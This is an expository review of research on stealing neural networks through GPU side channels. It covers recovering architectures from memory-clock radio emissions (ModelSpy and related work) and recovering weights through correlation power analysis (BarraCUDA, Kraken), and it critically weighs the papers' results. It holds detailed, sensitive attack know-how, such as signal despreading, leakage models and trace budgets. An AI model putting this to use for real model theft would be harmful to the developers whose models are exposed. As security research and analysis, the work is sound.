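The strongest of these emissions come from the GPU's memory. A graphics card stores the network's weights and intermediate results in memory chips mounted around the GPU, and fast clocks synchronize the transfers. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Graphics Peeping Unit*, searched the radio spectrum around six AMD and NVIDIA cards. They could barely detect the core clocks, but the memory clocks stood out. Horvath and colleagues also found that the memory clock stood out on the RTX 4090.

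A graphics card normally changes its memory clock frequency to save energy, so the emission at any one frequency appears and disappears as the workload changes. Zhan and colleagues used this on-off pattern to identify which of 50 websites someone was opening. The pattern would be of little use for recovering a neural network's architecture, because the clock stays at one high frequency during inference.

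The researchers had considered fixing the clock at its highest setting as a defense, but doing so produced a better signal. On all three of their NVIDIA cards, a new emission appeared at one eighth of the memory's data rate. Its strength varied with how much data the GPU was reading and writing, so it was a carrier for information about memory activity. With this signal, they identified websites on an RTX 3060 89.1% of the time, compared with 63.9% from the on-off pattern. They did not find it on the AMD cards. They don't know which component produces it, but guess that it is a clock in the memory system.

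A neural network creates the same conditions without anyone changing the settings. Liang and colleagues noticed that an NVIDIA card jumps to a high performance level when a network starts, usually the second highest, and stays there. On the RTX 2080, the memory transfer rate at that level is 13,600 MHz, so the carrier should be at

13,600 / 8 = 1,700 MHz

A radio tuned to 1,700 MHz picked up clear peaks while the GPU was running a network. Each type of layer has its own pattern of memory accesses, so the carrier's strength over time forms a trace of the network.

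Zhan and colleagues also measured how far the memory clock's signal carries. With a computer case that had a translucent side panel, they could detect it from more than 3 meters away in almost every direction, and from some directions at 6 meters, the longest distance their office allowed. An all-metal case weakened the signal on the side where the panel had been, but in many other directions it still reached 3 meters or more.

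A 15 cm plaster wall reduced the signal by at most 1.3 decibels, or about a quarter of its power. A concrete wall of similar thickness reduced it by up to 8.6 decibels, leaving about a seventh of its power. Moving 2.7 times farther away would cause the same loss in the far field. These measurements show only where an attacker could detect the clock, and reading individual layers requires a cleaner signal.

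### Reversing the spread of the clock

The signal near 1,700 MHz is a cluster of peaks instead of a single one because of spread-spectrum clocking. Regulations limit how much energy a device may radiate at any one frequency, and a steady memory clock can exceed the limit. Manufacturers therefore vary the clock's frequency over a few megahertz, typically 30,000 to 33,000 times a second. The clock still radiates its energy but spends little time at any one frequency. On a GTX 1650, Zhan and colleagues found the carrier spread between 996 and 1,000 MHz.

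Spreading the signal across frequencies makes noise harder to remove. An attacker would normally keep only a narrow band around the carrier, but this cuts off much of the spread signal, including details that identify the layers. A wider band lets in too much noise. Liang and colleagues therefore reverse the spreading before they filter.

They write the clock's frequency at time t as

f(t) = f_c + K m(t)

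where f_c is the nominal frequency, m(t) is the repeating pattern of variation and K is a constant. A wave's phase is its position within its cycle, and it builds up from the frequency over time. The variation therefore has the effect of multiplying a steady carrier by

θ(t) = exp(j2π ∫₀ᵗ K m(u) du)

where j is the square root of −1. This factor changes the phase of the signal but not its strength, which is the part that follows the memory accesses. Dividing the recording by θ(t) gives back a steady carrier with the same changes in strength.

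Manufacturers do not publish m(t), so the attacker must measure it on their own card of the same model. They fix the card at the right performance level, record its carrier and calculate how much the phase changes from each sample to the next. For a steady carrier the change would be constant, so any variation reveals the pattern. Since the pattern repeats about every 30 microseconds, the attacker can average several repetitions to reduce noise. They then slide the averaged pattern along the victim's recording until the two line up, add up its phase changes into a running total Φ, and multiply each sample of the recording by e^(−jΦ).

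On the RTX 2080, reversing the spreading gathered the carrier's energy into a band from 1,699.8 to 1,700.2 MHz. Liang and colleagues then kept only the signal between 1,699.3 and 1,700.7 MHz. They tried this on a recording made from 2 meters away through an office wall. After filtering alone, one of the convolutional layers was hardly recognizable, but when they reversed the spreading first, most of the layers' important features survived.

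### Reading layers from shape and length

In the cleaned trace, a convolutional layer starts with strong oscillations, follows an arc and ends with a gap. A dense layer is more even, and batch normalization appears as tall, closely spaced spikes. A layer's size changes the height and length of its segment, but the general shape stays recognizable.

Short steps such as ReLU, pooling and softmax are much harder to see because they use the memory too little to leave a distinctive mark, so the attacker has to infer them. In a trace of VGG16, the third convolutional layer took about half as long as the second, which suggests that a pooling step between them had shrunk the image. For activation functions, Liang and colleagues assume a ReLU after every convolutional or dense layer except the last. They say a sigmoid would take long enough to notice.

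The researchers estimate a convolutional layer's hyperparameters from the length of its segment. Well-known networks use only a few of the possible combinations of filter size, stride and number of filters, and the researchers measured 20 combinations for each of two input sizes. The table gives the average segment lengths in radio samples, each followed by its standard deviation, for 3 × 3 filters on a 224 × 224 input with 64 channels.

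| Number of filters | Length with stride 1 | Length with stride 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 14,192 ± 363 | 9,658 ± 271 |
| 64 | 27,479 ± 276 | 10,047 ± 143 |
| 128 | 52,760 ± 247 | 17,853 ± 277 |
| 256 | 103,770 ± 496 | 35,178 ± 451 |
| 512 | 164,091 ± 1,513 | 67,564 ± 171 |

Most of these lengths are easy to tell apart. With a stride of 2, however, the averages for 32 and 64 filters differ by only 389 samples, perhaps because the smaller layer leaves part of the GPU idle. One recording often wouldn't be enough to decide between them. Liang and colleagues suggest recording several inferences and choosing the most likely combination. If the errors are independent, averaging 16 recordings would cut the standard deviations to about 68 and 36 samples, small enough to distinguish the two filter counts.

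The attacker can't calculate these lengths from the number of multiplications. On a 96 × 96 input, a layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 took 5,411 samples with a stride of 1 and 12,316 with a stride of 2, even though the larger stride has about a quarter as many filter positions. The software probably switched to a different way of computing the layer. So the attacker has to measure every combination on their own card, for each input size the victim might use.

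Liang and colleagues tested the approach on VGG16 and ResNet18, first with a clear path and then through a 16 cm drywall. In both cases the convolutional and dense layers were easy to find. In ResNet18, they could distinguish batch normalization and addition from the larger layers but had trouble telling the two apart.

The researchers call their results preliminary and give no accuracy figures. They also knew which networks they were looking at, which makes it easier to label a trace by eye. The experiment shows that information about the architecture reaches the antenna, but not how often an attacker could correctly recover the architecture of an unfamiliar network.

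### How ModelSpy models the signal

Xiao and colleagues describe what the antenna receives as a product:

s_EM(t) = s_carrier(t) × s_DNN(t)

The first factor is the carrier. With spread-spectrum clocking, it is a sum of many steady waves at slightly different frequencies:

s_carrier(t) = Σ Aₙ exp(j2πfₙt), with fₙ = f_clk − n f_m

Here f_clk is the frequency of the clock, f_m is how many times a second the spreading pattern repeats, and Aₙ is the strength of each wave. The second factor represents the memory accesses of the network as a series of sudden steps:

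s_DNN(t) = Σ Bₘ u(t − tₘ)

The function u is 0 before time tₘ and 1 afterwards, and Bₘ is the size of the step.

A sudden step spreads energy over a wide range of frequencies. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why they could detect the same inference anywhere from 5 to 6 GHz, although the memory clocks of their cards run above 6 GHz, beyond the range of their radio. The explanation seems incomplete because, in their formula, a component's strength is inversely proportional to its frequency offset from the carrier, so a component 1 GHz away would be 100,000 times weaker than one 10 kHz away. They mention voltage regulators and memory refresh circuits as other possible carrier sources, and one of these may be producing the signal.

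The attack works as long as the signal follows the GPU's memory accesses. Xiao and colleagues compared the signal with the GPU's record of memory reads and writes and found that the two rose and fell together, apart from small differences they attributed to other activity on the card. They tuned their radio to 5 GHz to avoid Wi-Fi, which uses 5.15 to 5.85 GHz.

The radio takes 8 million samples a second. ModelSpy replaces brief spikes with the median of the surrounding samples, rescales the signal to reduce the effect of distance, and averages it down to 10,000 readings a second, without reversing the spreading. That rate is less than a quarter of what Maia and colleagues got from their cheap sensor at the power cable. A ResNet-101 runs in about 0.1 seconds, which gives roughly 1,000 readings for more than 300 steps, or about three per step.

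### From readings to layers

With so few readings per step, ModelSpy relies heavily on context. Its reconstruction network has three stages, which Xiao and colleagues train together. The first uses a transformer, which can relate any part of the trace to any other. A transformer's memory and computation grow with the square of its input length, so convolutional layers first shorten the trace by a factor of 20. Other layers then expand the result back to the trace's original length, and direct connections between the two sets of layers preserve some of the detail.

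ModelSpy's second stage assigns a layer type to each reading. The third uses 11 small networks, each of which estimates one hyperparameter at every reading within a layer, and keeps the most common estimate. ModelSpy has no counterpart to Maia and colleagues' integer program.

The attack needs many labeled examples for training. Radio recordings are slow to label because the radio and the GPU do not share a clock. Layers of the same type can also produce different signals. In one 12-layer network, the software computed some convolutions as matrix products and others with Fourier transforms, and the two methods looked different in the trace.

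Xiao and colleagues therefore did most of the training on recordings of memory activity. NVIDIA's profiling software logs memory reads and writes together with the layer that is running, so a script can collect and label these recordings automatically. The attacker needs the software only on their own computer. They pretrained the network on memory recordings with some added noise, then fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of radio recordings.

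Of the 141,000 inference trials reported on five GPUs, 115,000 are memory recordings and only 26,000 are radio recordings. Half of the radio recordings were used for fine-tuning and half for testing. The test set came from 260 architectures that did not appear in the training data.

Pretraining raised the share of radio readings that the network labeled correctly from 92.5% to 97.6%, and hyperparameter accuracy from 86.2% to about 94%.

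### What ModelSpy recovered

The 97.6% accuracy is an average over the five GPUs, with the antenna 1 meter from the computer. Like the accuracy Maia and colleagues reported, it is calculated over readings rather than steps, which gives long layers the most weight. Accuracy was above 92.3% for most layer types but lower for dense layers, batch normalization, average pooling and addition.

The average edit distance was 0.14, or about one correction for every seven steps. It varied a lot between families of networks:

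| Family | Edit distance |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.046 |
| VGG | 0.079 |
| BERT (a transformer for text) | 0.093 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.20 |

For a ResNet-101, an error rate of 0.20 means more than 60 wrong steps. An attacker who recognized the network's family could correct many of them from the published design, but a completely new network of the same depth would have no published design to consult.

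Xiao and colleagues also applied Maia and colleagues' method to the radio recordings, after cleaning them in the same way. It labeled 87.1% of readings correctly and had an edit distance of 0.49. The comparison slightly favors ModelSpy, which was pretrained, while the older method trained only on radio recordings. Without pretraining, ModelSpy's lead in labeling accuracy shrinks from 10.5 percentage points to 5.4.

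ModelSpy estimated 94.0% of hyperparameters correctly overall. Accuracy was above 89.6% for convolutional and transformer layers. The transformer hyperparameters include the number of attention heads and the hidden size, which is how many numbers represent each token. Accuracy was lower for dense layers (84.2%) and for LSTMs (78.3%), which run as many short operations.

Xiao and colleagues trained four of the reconstructed networks on CIFAR-10, and each scored within about one percentage point of its original. Even the ResNet-101 reconstruction did, although it had many wrong steps, so a similar score is weak evidence that a copy is exact.

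Like Maia and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues used their reconstructions to fool the original networks. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 44% to 64% of the time, depending on the victim network. Its success rate was at most 4 percentage points below that of an attack using the exact architecture, and on average about 23 points above that of an attack combining several standard networks.

Most of that benefit may come from identifying the right family of architectures. Against a ResNet-101, an attacker who guessed ResNet-34 succeeded 56% of the time, the same as one who used the reconstruction. Against a vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to images, attacks using the reconstruction succeeded 59% of the time, while attacks using any of the convolutional networks succeeded at most 20% of the time.

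### Distance, walls and unfamiliar hardware

Xiao and colleagues tested other conditions on an RTX 3060 Ti, using 100 unseen networks per condition. With no obstacle, hyperparameter accuracy on this card was 88.4%, somewhat below the overall average.

| Condition | Readings labeled correctly | Hyperparameters correct |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
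| Concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Wi-Fi access point 2 m from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |
| Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |

Distance reduced ModelSpy's accuracy more than walls did. At 5 meters, it correctly labeled about 87% of readings and estimated 81.7% of hyperparameters. At 7 meters, labeling accuracy fell to 42.3%. The 6-meter range and the 97.6% accuracy come from different experiments, though they often appear together, including in the paper's abstract. In a preliminary test, a parabolic antenna extended the range to more than 10 meters.

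The attacker does not need to know the victim's GPU model, but a wrong guess lowers accuracy. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on one RTX 30-series card and tested it on another from the same series, it labeled 91.6% of readings correctly on average. For the two 40-series cards, the average was 85.5%. When the training and test cards came from different series, the average fell to 70.5%, with individual results as low as 60.3%. An attacker might be able to narrow down the model in advance because, as Zhan and colleagues point out, many cards have their own set of memory clock frequencies.

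Accuracy also depends on the software framework. When trained only on PyTorch, ModelSpy labeled 66.9% of TensorFlow readings correctly. Training on both frameworks raised this to 95.0%, and the extra training is fairly easy because the collection of memory recordings is automated.

### How practical the attack is

ModelSpy's equipment fits in a 20-liter backpack, and an average recording takes 0.12 seconds. Xiao and colleagues imagine an attacker posing as a maintenance worker and walking down the corridor outside an AI company's office. Their through-wall test, with the radio hidden in a backpack in the next room, comes fairly close to this scenario. It is less clear whether the target computer in a real attack would be running a suitable workload.

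All of the ModelSpy recordings used batches of 64 to 784 inputs. A company processing a large collection of images might well use batches that size, but the paper's main example is a self-driving car, which has to respond to images as they arrive and would probably use much smaller batches. Small batches may still leak a usable signal. On the RTX 2080, Liang and colleagues found one from a single 96 × 96 image, though not from a batch of three 28 × 28 images. Nobody has tested ModelSpy's accuracy with such small batches.

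The test networks had 2 to 152 layers and included convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. ModelSpy can recover new architectures built from layer types in its training data, but does poorly on layer types or hyperparameters missing from that data, such as filters with an even width. Merged steps reduced accuracy only slightly once Xiao and colleagues added labels for them. They show sample traces from large language models such as Llama, with visible attention layers, but do not report how accurately ModelSpy reconstructs these models.

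Xiao and colleagues also report no test of ModelSpy with another GPU running nearby. Zhan and colleagues could separate two similar cards because the cards' clocks ran at very slightly different frequencies. ModelSpy uses the overall signal strength in its band, so it probably couldn't separate the signals of two cards. The same problem arises when one large model runs on several GPUs. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas and leave the question to future work.

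The Popular Science headline *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* goes well beyond the experiments. The attacker does not break into anything, and none of the GPUs tested was a server model. Xiao and colleagues tested the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti, which they call high-end, though all are below the 80 and 90 models at the top of NVIDIA's consumer range. Liang and colleagues also tested a consumer card, as did Zhan and colleagues.

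Extrapolating from these cards to data-center GPUs is hard. Consumer cards have separate memory chips spread around the circuit board. GPUs such as the H200 have stacked memory in the same package as the processor, with much shorter connections, so their emissions could differ in strength and frequency. Data-center GPUs also usually sit in metal racks among many others doing similar work, and an antenna outside the room would pick up a mix of whatever emissions escaped the racks.

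## Recovering weights by correlating predictions with measurements

An attacker who has reconstructed a network's architecture still needs its weights. Most of the evidence that attackers can recover weights from a GPU comes from two papers by Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*. Both use correlation analysis, in which the attacker guesses a weight, predicts the measurements it would produce, and compares them with the real ones. Batina and colleagues used the same method on microcontrollers.

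### Guessing one weight at a time

Suppose a filter has nine weights, each an 8-bit whole number. The output depends on all nine, so an attacker who tried to predict only the output would face 2⁷² possible combinations, far too many to test. But the GPU doesn't compute the output in one step. It keeps a running total in a register and adds to it:

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j·x_j

Here w_j is the weight at step j, x_j is the input it multiplies, and the total starts at s_0 = 0. Researchers call these running totals partial sums.

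If the attacker knows the inputs and the previous partial sum, the only unknown is w_j, which has 256 possible values. Once they find it, they can calculate s_j and move on to the next weight. Nine weights take 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses. The bias changes the total once more at the end, so the attacker can recover it in the same way. They then work through the layers from first to last, as Batina and colleagues did.

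Errors in this approach carry forward because each step relies on the ones before it. A wrong weight makes the next partial sum wrong, and a badly recovered layer gives the attacker the wrong inputs for the next layer.

### Turning a guess into a prediction

To predict the signal, the attacker needs a leakage model, a formula that relates the data to the power the chip uses. The two common models count bits. One uses the Hamming weight of a value, which is the number of 1s in its binary form. This model often describes the signal when a value travels along a bus, the set of wires that connects parts of a chip. The other uses the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that change when a new value replaces the old one in a register. If 6 (0110 in binary) overwrites 13 (1101), three bits change, so the Hamming distance is 3, while the Hamming weight of 6 is 2.

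In a small example, the secret weight is 3 and the device's signal is exactly the Hamming weight of the product of the weight and the input. The attacker runs the device on the inputs 5, 12 and 7. The table shows each product in decimal and binary, with its number of set bits in parentheses.

| Input | True weight 3 | Guess 2 | Guess 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 = 1111 (4) | 10 = 1010 (2) | 30 = 11110 (4) |
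| 12 | 36 = 100100 (2) | 24 = 11000 (2) | 72 = 1001000 (2) |
| 7 | 21 = 10101 (3) | 14 = 1110 (3) | 42 = 101010 (3) |

The attacker measures 4, 2 and 3, and compares this with each guess using the correlation coefficient

ρ = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where hᵢ is the prediction for input i, tᵢ is the measurement, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages. The result is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The units don't matter, so the attacker doesn't need to know how many millivolts one bit is worth. Guess 3 has a correlation of 1 and guess 2 a correlation of exactly 0.

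Guess 6 also has a correlation of 1. Doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end, so the number of set bits stays the same for every input, and more traces wouldn't help. *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* (2023) describes the same problem in simulated hardware, where values that differ from the true one by a bit shift give similar correlations.

The attacker can distinguish the two weights by using a later partial sum. Suppose the register already holds 1 when the GPU adds the product. With a weight of 3, the new totals are 16, 37 and 22, which have 1, 3 and 3 set bits. With a weight of 6, they are 31, 73 and 43, which have 5, 3 and 4 set bits. The predictions differ because doubling the weight no longer doubles the total.

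An attacker has no earlier sum to use when recovering the first weight in a filter. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, solved this by guessing the first two weights together from the second partial sum. With 8-bit weights there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 pairs to try, which is still a small search. Doubling both weights would still double every positive sum, but a weight above 63 has no double within the 8-bit range. The first product was a poor target anyway on their test chip, an FPGA, because the chip loaded the next input at the same moment, which affected the signal more than the product did.

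### Why a GPU takes so many traces

In practice, other activity on the chip contributes far more to the signal than the register under attack, so the correlation for the right guess is close to zero. Wrong guesses also have small correlations by chance, typically about 1/√N with N traces. The largest correlation among tens of thousands of wrong guesses may be about four times that. Distinguishing a right guess with a correlation of 0.01 would therefore take about 160,000 traces, and one with a correlation of 0.001 would take about 16 million.

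Attacking a simple chip takes far fewer traces. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) recovered all 32 bits of a weight from a microcontroller running at 7.37 MHz. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more. It also used 50,000 earlier traces with known weights, recorded on the same board, and targeted only the first weight of the first layer.

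Brosch and colleagues measured how much parallel work hinders the attack. They programmed their FPGA with a varying number of units, each multiplying the same input by a different weight, and measured the power consumption of the whole chip. With eight or more units, wrong guesses had higher correlations than the right one, even with 100,000 traces. In a simulation without noise, the limit was about 15 units. More traces average out random noise but do not remove the effect of neighboring units that process the same inputs.

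Even the Jetson Nano has 128 cores. Brosch and colleagues conclude that an attack on highly parallel hardware needs a probe that picks up signals from only a small part of the chip. Both of Horvath and colleagues' near-field attacks use such a probe.

### How BarraCUDA finds a weight in the trace

Horvath and colleagues presented *BarraCUDA* at USENIX Security 2025. They assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can measure the victim's device while it processes known inputs, and owns a profiling device that can run the same architecture with weights the attacker chooses.

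The attacker first has to find out which partial sums the GPU computes, because the software can add the products in different orders or combine several in one instruction. NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code of TensorRT's GPU functions, so Horvath and colleagues converted the compiled programs into assembly language, a readable list of the chip's instructions. For each convolution, the program sets up 64 registers for the running totals, then repeatedly loads inputs and weights and multiplies them, and finally adds the biases and applies ReLU. The signal drops almost to zero between these three stages, so the attacker can locate each one in a trace.

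Next, the attacker looks for the moment when the GPU handles a particular weight. For this, the researchers ran a leakage test on the profiling device, varying only that weight. At each point in the traces, they compared the fixed set with the random set by calculating

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average signals in the two sets, v₁ and v₂ are their variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces. They marked a point as a possible leak if t was above 4.5 or below −4.5. With about 30,000 traces, the first weight showed up near the start of the multiplications, while the bias gave a much clearer peak.

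Chance alone pushes t above 4.5 or below -4.5 at about 7 points in a million. A trace of one layer on the Jetson Nano had 400,000 points, so two or three false alarms would be normal. The researchers therefore checked a few of the weights by correlating the traces with the expected partial sums, which confirmed the leaks.

The GPU's clock is unsteady, so the same operation occurs at slightly different points in different traces. Horvath and colleagues found the leaks with elastic alignment, which matches distinctive patterns along the whole trace but blurs some of the signal. For the attack, they returned to the raw traces and, for each leak, shifted every trace until a short section around the leak lined up.

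The weights on the Jetson Nano were 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16), which store a sign, an exponent and a 10-bit fraction. Trained weights mostly lie between −5 and 5, which leaves about 35,000 candidates for each weight. The researchers wrote their own GPU program to correlate the predictions for every candidate with millions of measured traces. It ran at least five times as fast as an existing program on a CPU.

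### What BarraCUDA recovered

The target was a variation of EfficientNet-B0, a published image classifier. On the Jetson Orin Nano, the weights were 8-bit whole numbers (INT8).

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | FP16 | INT8 |
| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
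| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The attacker can reuse the same traces for every weight, so a larger network mainly adds computing time. On the Orin Nano, recovering a weight took about 300,000 traces on average. Processing 16 images at once instead of one raised the number of threads from 512 to 7,232, but 500,000 traces were still enough. A small GPU can run only some of its threads at a time, so the extra ones mostly make the layer take longer.

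The experiment was easier than a real theft. The network had random weights instead of trained ones. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares three authors with *BarraCUDA*, the experiment also used the true earlier weights and inputs when attacking each new weight. A mistake therefore could not affect later guesses.

Qaiss and colleagues simulated this setup and adjusted the noise until the results matched the original experiment's. With 12.24 million traces, the simulated attack exactly recovered 741 of the 864 weights in the first layer and 220 of the 288 in the second. With that many traces, the physical attack probably missed some weights too.

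### The barrier in deeper INT8 layers

An INT8 weight has only 256 possible values, so it should be easier to find than an FP16 weight, and in the first layer it was. But on the Orin Nano, a single instruction multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds all four products to the total, so the GPU never stores a partial sum that depends on just one of the four weights.

The first layer had only one input channel, so three of the four places were empty. Deeper layers fill all four, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, which gives 256⁴ = 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations. If search time grew in proportion to the number of candidates, the FP16 rate of 35,000 candidates in six minutes would mean more than a year on one GPU for each group of four weights. Horvath and colleagues said this was beyond their resources, though not beyond those of a well-funded company or state.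 The biases posed the same problem, since each one is a single 32-bit number in this version of the network.

The attacker can get around the barrier by setting three of the four inputs to zero, which cancels three of the weights and leaves 256 candidates for the fourth. Horvath and colleagues did this on a separate test network with one dense layer of 512 neurons and 784 inputs, and again needed about 300,000 traces per weight. All the neurons receive the same inputs, so the attacker can reuse the same traces for the whole layer.

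The attacker doesn't directly set the inputs to a deeper layer. ReLU produces many zeros, so the attacker could run the network on random inputs and keep only the traces in which the right three values are zero. If half the values were zero, independently of one another, about one trace in eight would qualify, and collecting 300,000 useful traces would take about 2.4 million recordings. The attacker could also try to calculate network inputs that produce zeros in the right places. Horvath and colleagues suggested both methods but did not test them on deeper layers.

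### Kraken and the Tensor Cores

*BarraCUDA* targeted a GPU's general-purpose cores, but newer software does most of its matrix multiplication on Tensor Cores. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues attacked the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano running a small network with two convolutional layers.

*BarraCUDA*'s leakage model predicts the result of a single thread and treats the rest of the chip as noise. A Tensor Core instruction, however, multiplies each weight by 16 different inputs at the same time and writes the 16 results to registers across the warp. The attacker can predict all of these results from one guess. Horvath and colleagues' warp-level model adds up the bit changes:

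P = Σ HD(s_old, s_new)

where HD is the Hamming distance, s_old and s_new are the values in a register before and after the instruction, and the sum runs over the 16 results.

Predicting several registers together can reduce the number of traces an attacker needs. Suppose, as an idealized case, that 16 registers contribute equally and independently to the signal, and nothing else does. A prediction for one register would have a correlation ρ of 1/√16 = 0.25 with the total, while a prediction for all 16 would have a correlation of 1. The number of traces needed is roughly proportional to 1/ρ², so predicting all 16 would take about a sixteenth as many traces as predicting one. On a real chip, the gain also depends on the other activity near the probe.

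The researchers also got information from the timing, because a filter slides over the whole image and the GPU uses each weight many times during one inference. They added the signal values from two or three moments when the GPU used the same weight, squared the sum, and correlated the result with the sum of the warp-level predictions. Cryptographers call an attack that combines several points of a trace a higher-order attack. They normally use it to defeat masking, which mixes random numbers into the data, but here it reduces the number of traces needed.

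With these methods, Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 weights in the first layer. For one weight, combining three moments ranked the correct value first after about 10,000 traces. The paper gives conflicting averages for the warp-level model alone, with 300,000 traces in one sentence and 100,000 in the next.

Horvath and colleagues contrast this with the millions of traces that *BarraCUDA* required. That comparison is fair for the FP16 attack on the older board, but the INT8 attack on the Orin Nano needed about 300,000 on average. *Kraken* also had a harder target, with more parallel work and a clock of 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz. It is therefore hard to tell how many traces the new model saves on the same target.

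The attack also depended on chosen inputs. Each result in this layer combines four weights from a filter, so the researchers set three of the inputs to zero, as in *BarraCUDA*. They expect guessing all four weights at once to take more traces and more computation. All active SMs leaked weights, but some did not leak every weight, so an attacker may have to move the probe.

### A far-field test with a language model

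Horvath and colleagues also tried the warp-level model on an RTX 4090 desktop card, using an antenna and a software-defined radio. The card ran Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They looked at the first layer's query, key and value matrices, which the attention mechanism uses to relate tokens to one another.

They began with leakage tests, comparing traces recorded with a fixed weight to traces recorded with that one weight changed at random. With 300,000 traces, they found a difference for weights in the query and key matrices. In the key-matrix test, the antenna was 25 cm from the chip and the GPU processed 128 copies of the same input at once. Using identical inputs probably makes the signal stronger than the varied inputs of a real service would.

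Recovering a weight's value was harder. On this card, each stored result combines eight 16-bit weights, so guessing them all would mean trying 2¹²⁸ combinations. Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight. They used the usual range of weights in the layer to narrow the last one to 5,106 candidates.

They placed the antenna 100 cm from the chip, behind glass, and recorded 2 million traces, made up of 500 repetitions of each of 4,000 inputs. Averaging the repetitions reduced the noise. Then they ranked the candidates by correlation, counting from zero:

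| Matrix | Rank of the correct value among 5,106 candidates |
|---|---|
| Query | 0 |
| Key | 4 |
| Value | 11 |

A random ranking would put the correct value in the top 12 about once in 425 tries, so three such ranks are good evidence that the radiation depends on the weights. But the attack identified only one of the three weights, since an attacker wouldn't know that the correct values for the other two were ranked fifth and twelfth. The paper presents these weights as examples and gives no success rate for a larger set. With the antenna at 25 cm and no glass, 1 million traces gave better results than 2 million at 100 cm.

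Horvath and colleagues say the far-field attack is not yet practical, because a real attacker would not know the other seven weights. They describe a workaround in which the attacker keeps the other seven inputs fixed, so that their products add up to an unknown constant, and then guesses that constant together with the weight. The constant has up to 2³² possible values, so there are about 22 trillion combinations for each weight, compared with 35,000 in *BarraCUDA*'s FP16 attack.

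With a language model, an attacker can't freely change one input number while holding the others fixed, because the attacker can choose only the tokens, and the model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers. The alternative is to attack the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, but it is unclear in what order the Tensor Cores add the products.

### From a few weights to a whole network

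The following is a rough calculation, not one from either paper. EfficientNet-B0 has about 5.3 million weights. At six minutes each, recovering them would take

5,300,000 × 6 minutes ≈ 22,000 days ≈ 60 years

on one machine, or 22 days on 1,000 machines. The work does divide up well, because the filters in a layer are independent and several machines can share the candidates for one weight.

In slides from a 2024 talk, Horvath and colleagues estimated that recovering the weights of a network with 5 million weights would cost $50,000 to $60,000, based on five minutes per weight on an RTX 3080. This works out to only 12 to 14 cents per hour of GPU time. Even at that rate, the total is probably much more than training such a small network would cost, so a thief would mainly use the attack if the training data were hard to get.

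These estimates assume that later layers are as easy to attack as the first. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues expected to need no more traces for deeper layers. Qaiss and colleagues tested this in simulation and found that the number of traces needed grows roughly exponentially with depth.

The simulated attacker had an unrealistic advantage, a noiseless signal exactly equal to the Hamming distance or Hamming weight. Under these conditions, an attack on AES, a standard cipher, needs fewer than ten traces. The table shows how many traces the attacker needed to copy a trained image classifier without losing accuracy.

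| Network | Layers to recover | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 has about 10 million weights and ResNet-18 about 11 million, so depth seems to matter more than size. The attack on ResNet-18 still failed with 200,000 traces, and the computation for that one run would have cost over $5,000 at commercial prices.

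Deep layers are difficult to attack partly because their inputs vary less. A classifier gradually discards differences between images that don't affect its answer, and ReLU turns many values into zero. If an input is zero in every trace, the signal carries no information about its weight. Real photographs produced more varied inputs in deep layers than random pixels did. The researchers also improved the attack by choosing, for each weight, the position in the image where its inputs varied most.

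Using random weights, as *BarraCUDA* does, hides this problem or replaces it with another. When Qaiss and colleagues filled their small network with random weights between −5 and 5, the values grew so large that they overflowed the FP16 format from the fourth convolutional layer onward. Attacks on such a network show little about how hard it would be to recover the weights of a trained one.

Rounding also makes it harder to tell similar weights apart. FP16 numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. Suppose a partial sum is 9, the next input is 1, and the attacker wants to know whether the weight is 0.5 or its nearest neighbor, about 0.5005. The GPU rounds both totals to 9.5, so the two weights produce the same signal. Such ties become more common as the partial sums grow. Even with 150,000 noise-free traces, the attack could not recover every weight of the eight-layer network exactly.

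These small errors hardly matter. When rounding hides the difference between two weights from the attacker, that difference often has no effect on the network's output either. ReLU also removes many errors by turning negative values into zero. This is why 5,000 traces were enough to copy the eight-layer network accurately.

Noise is a much bigger obstacle. Qaiss and colleagues repeated the simulation with a trained EfficientNet-B0, the noise level they had estimated for *BarraCUDA* and the same 12.24 million traces. The simulated attacker, who this time had to rely on their own earlier guesses, exactly recovered only 293 of the 864 weights in the first layer and 5 of the 288 in the second.

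*Kraken*'s models might do better, since they extract more information from each trace. But Horvath and colleagues have reported near-field results with these models only for a first layer and with chosen inputs. Qaiss and colleagues doubt that better measurements and more traces will be enough to steal a whole network, and think it will take new methods.

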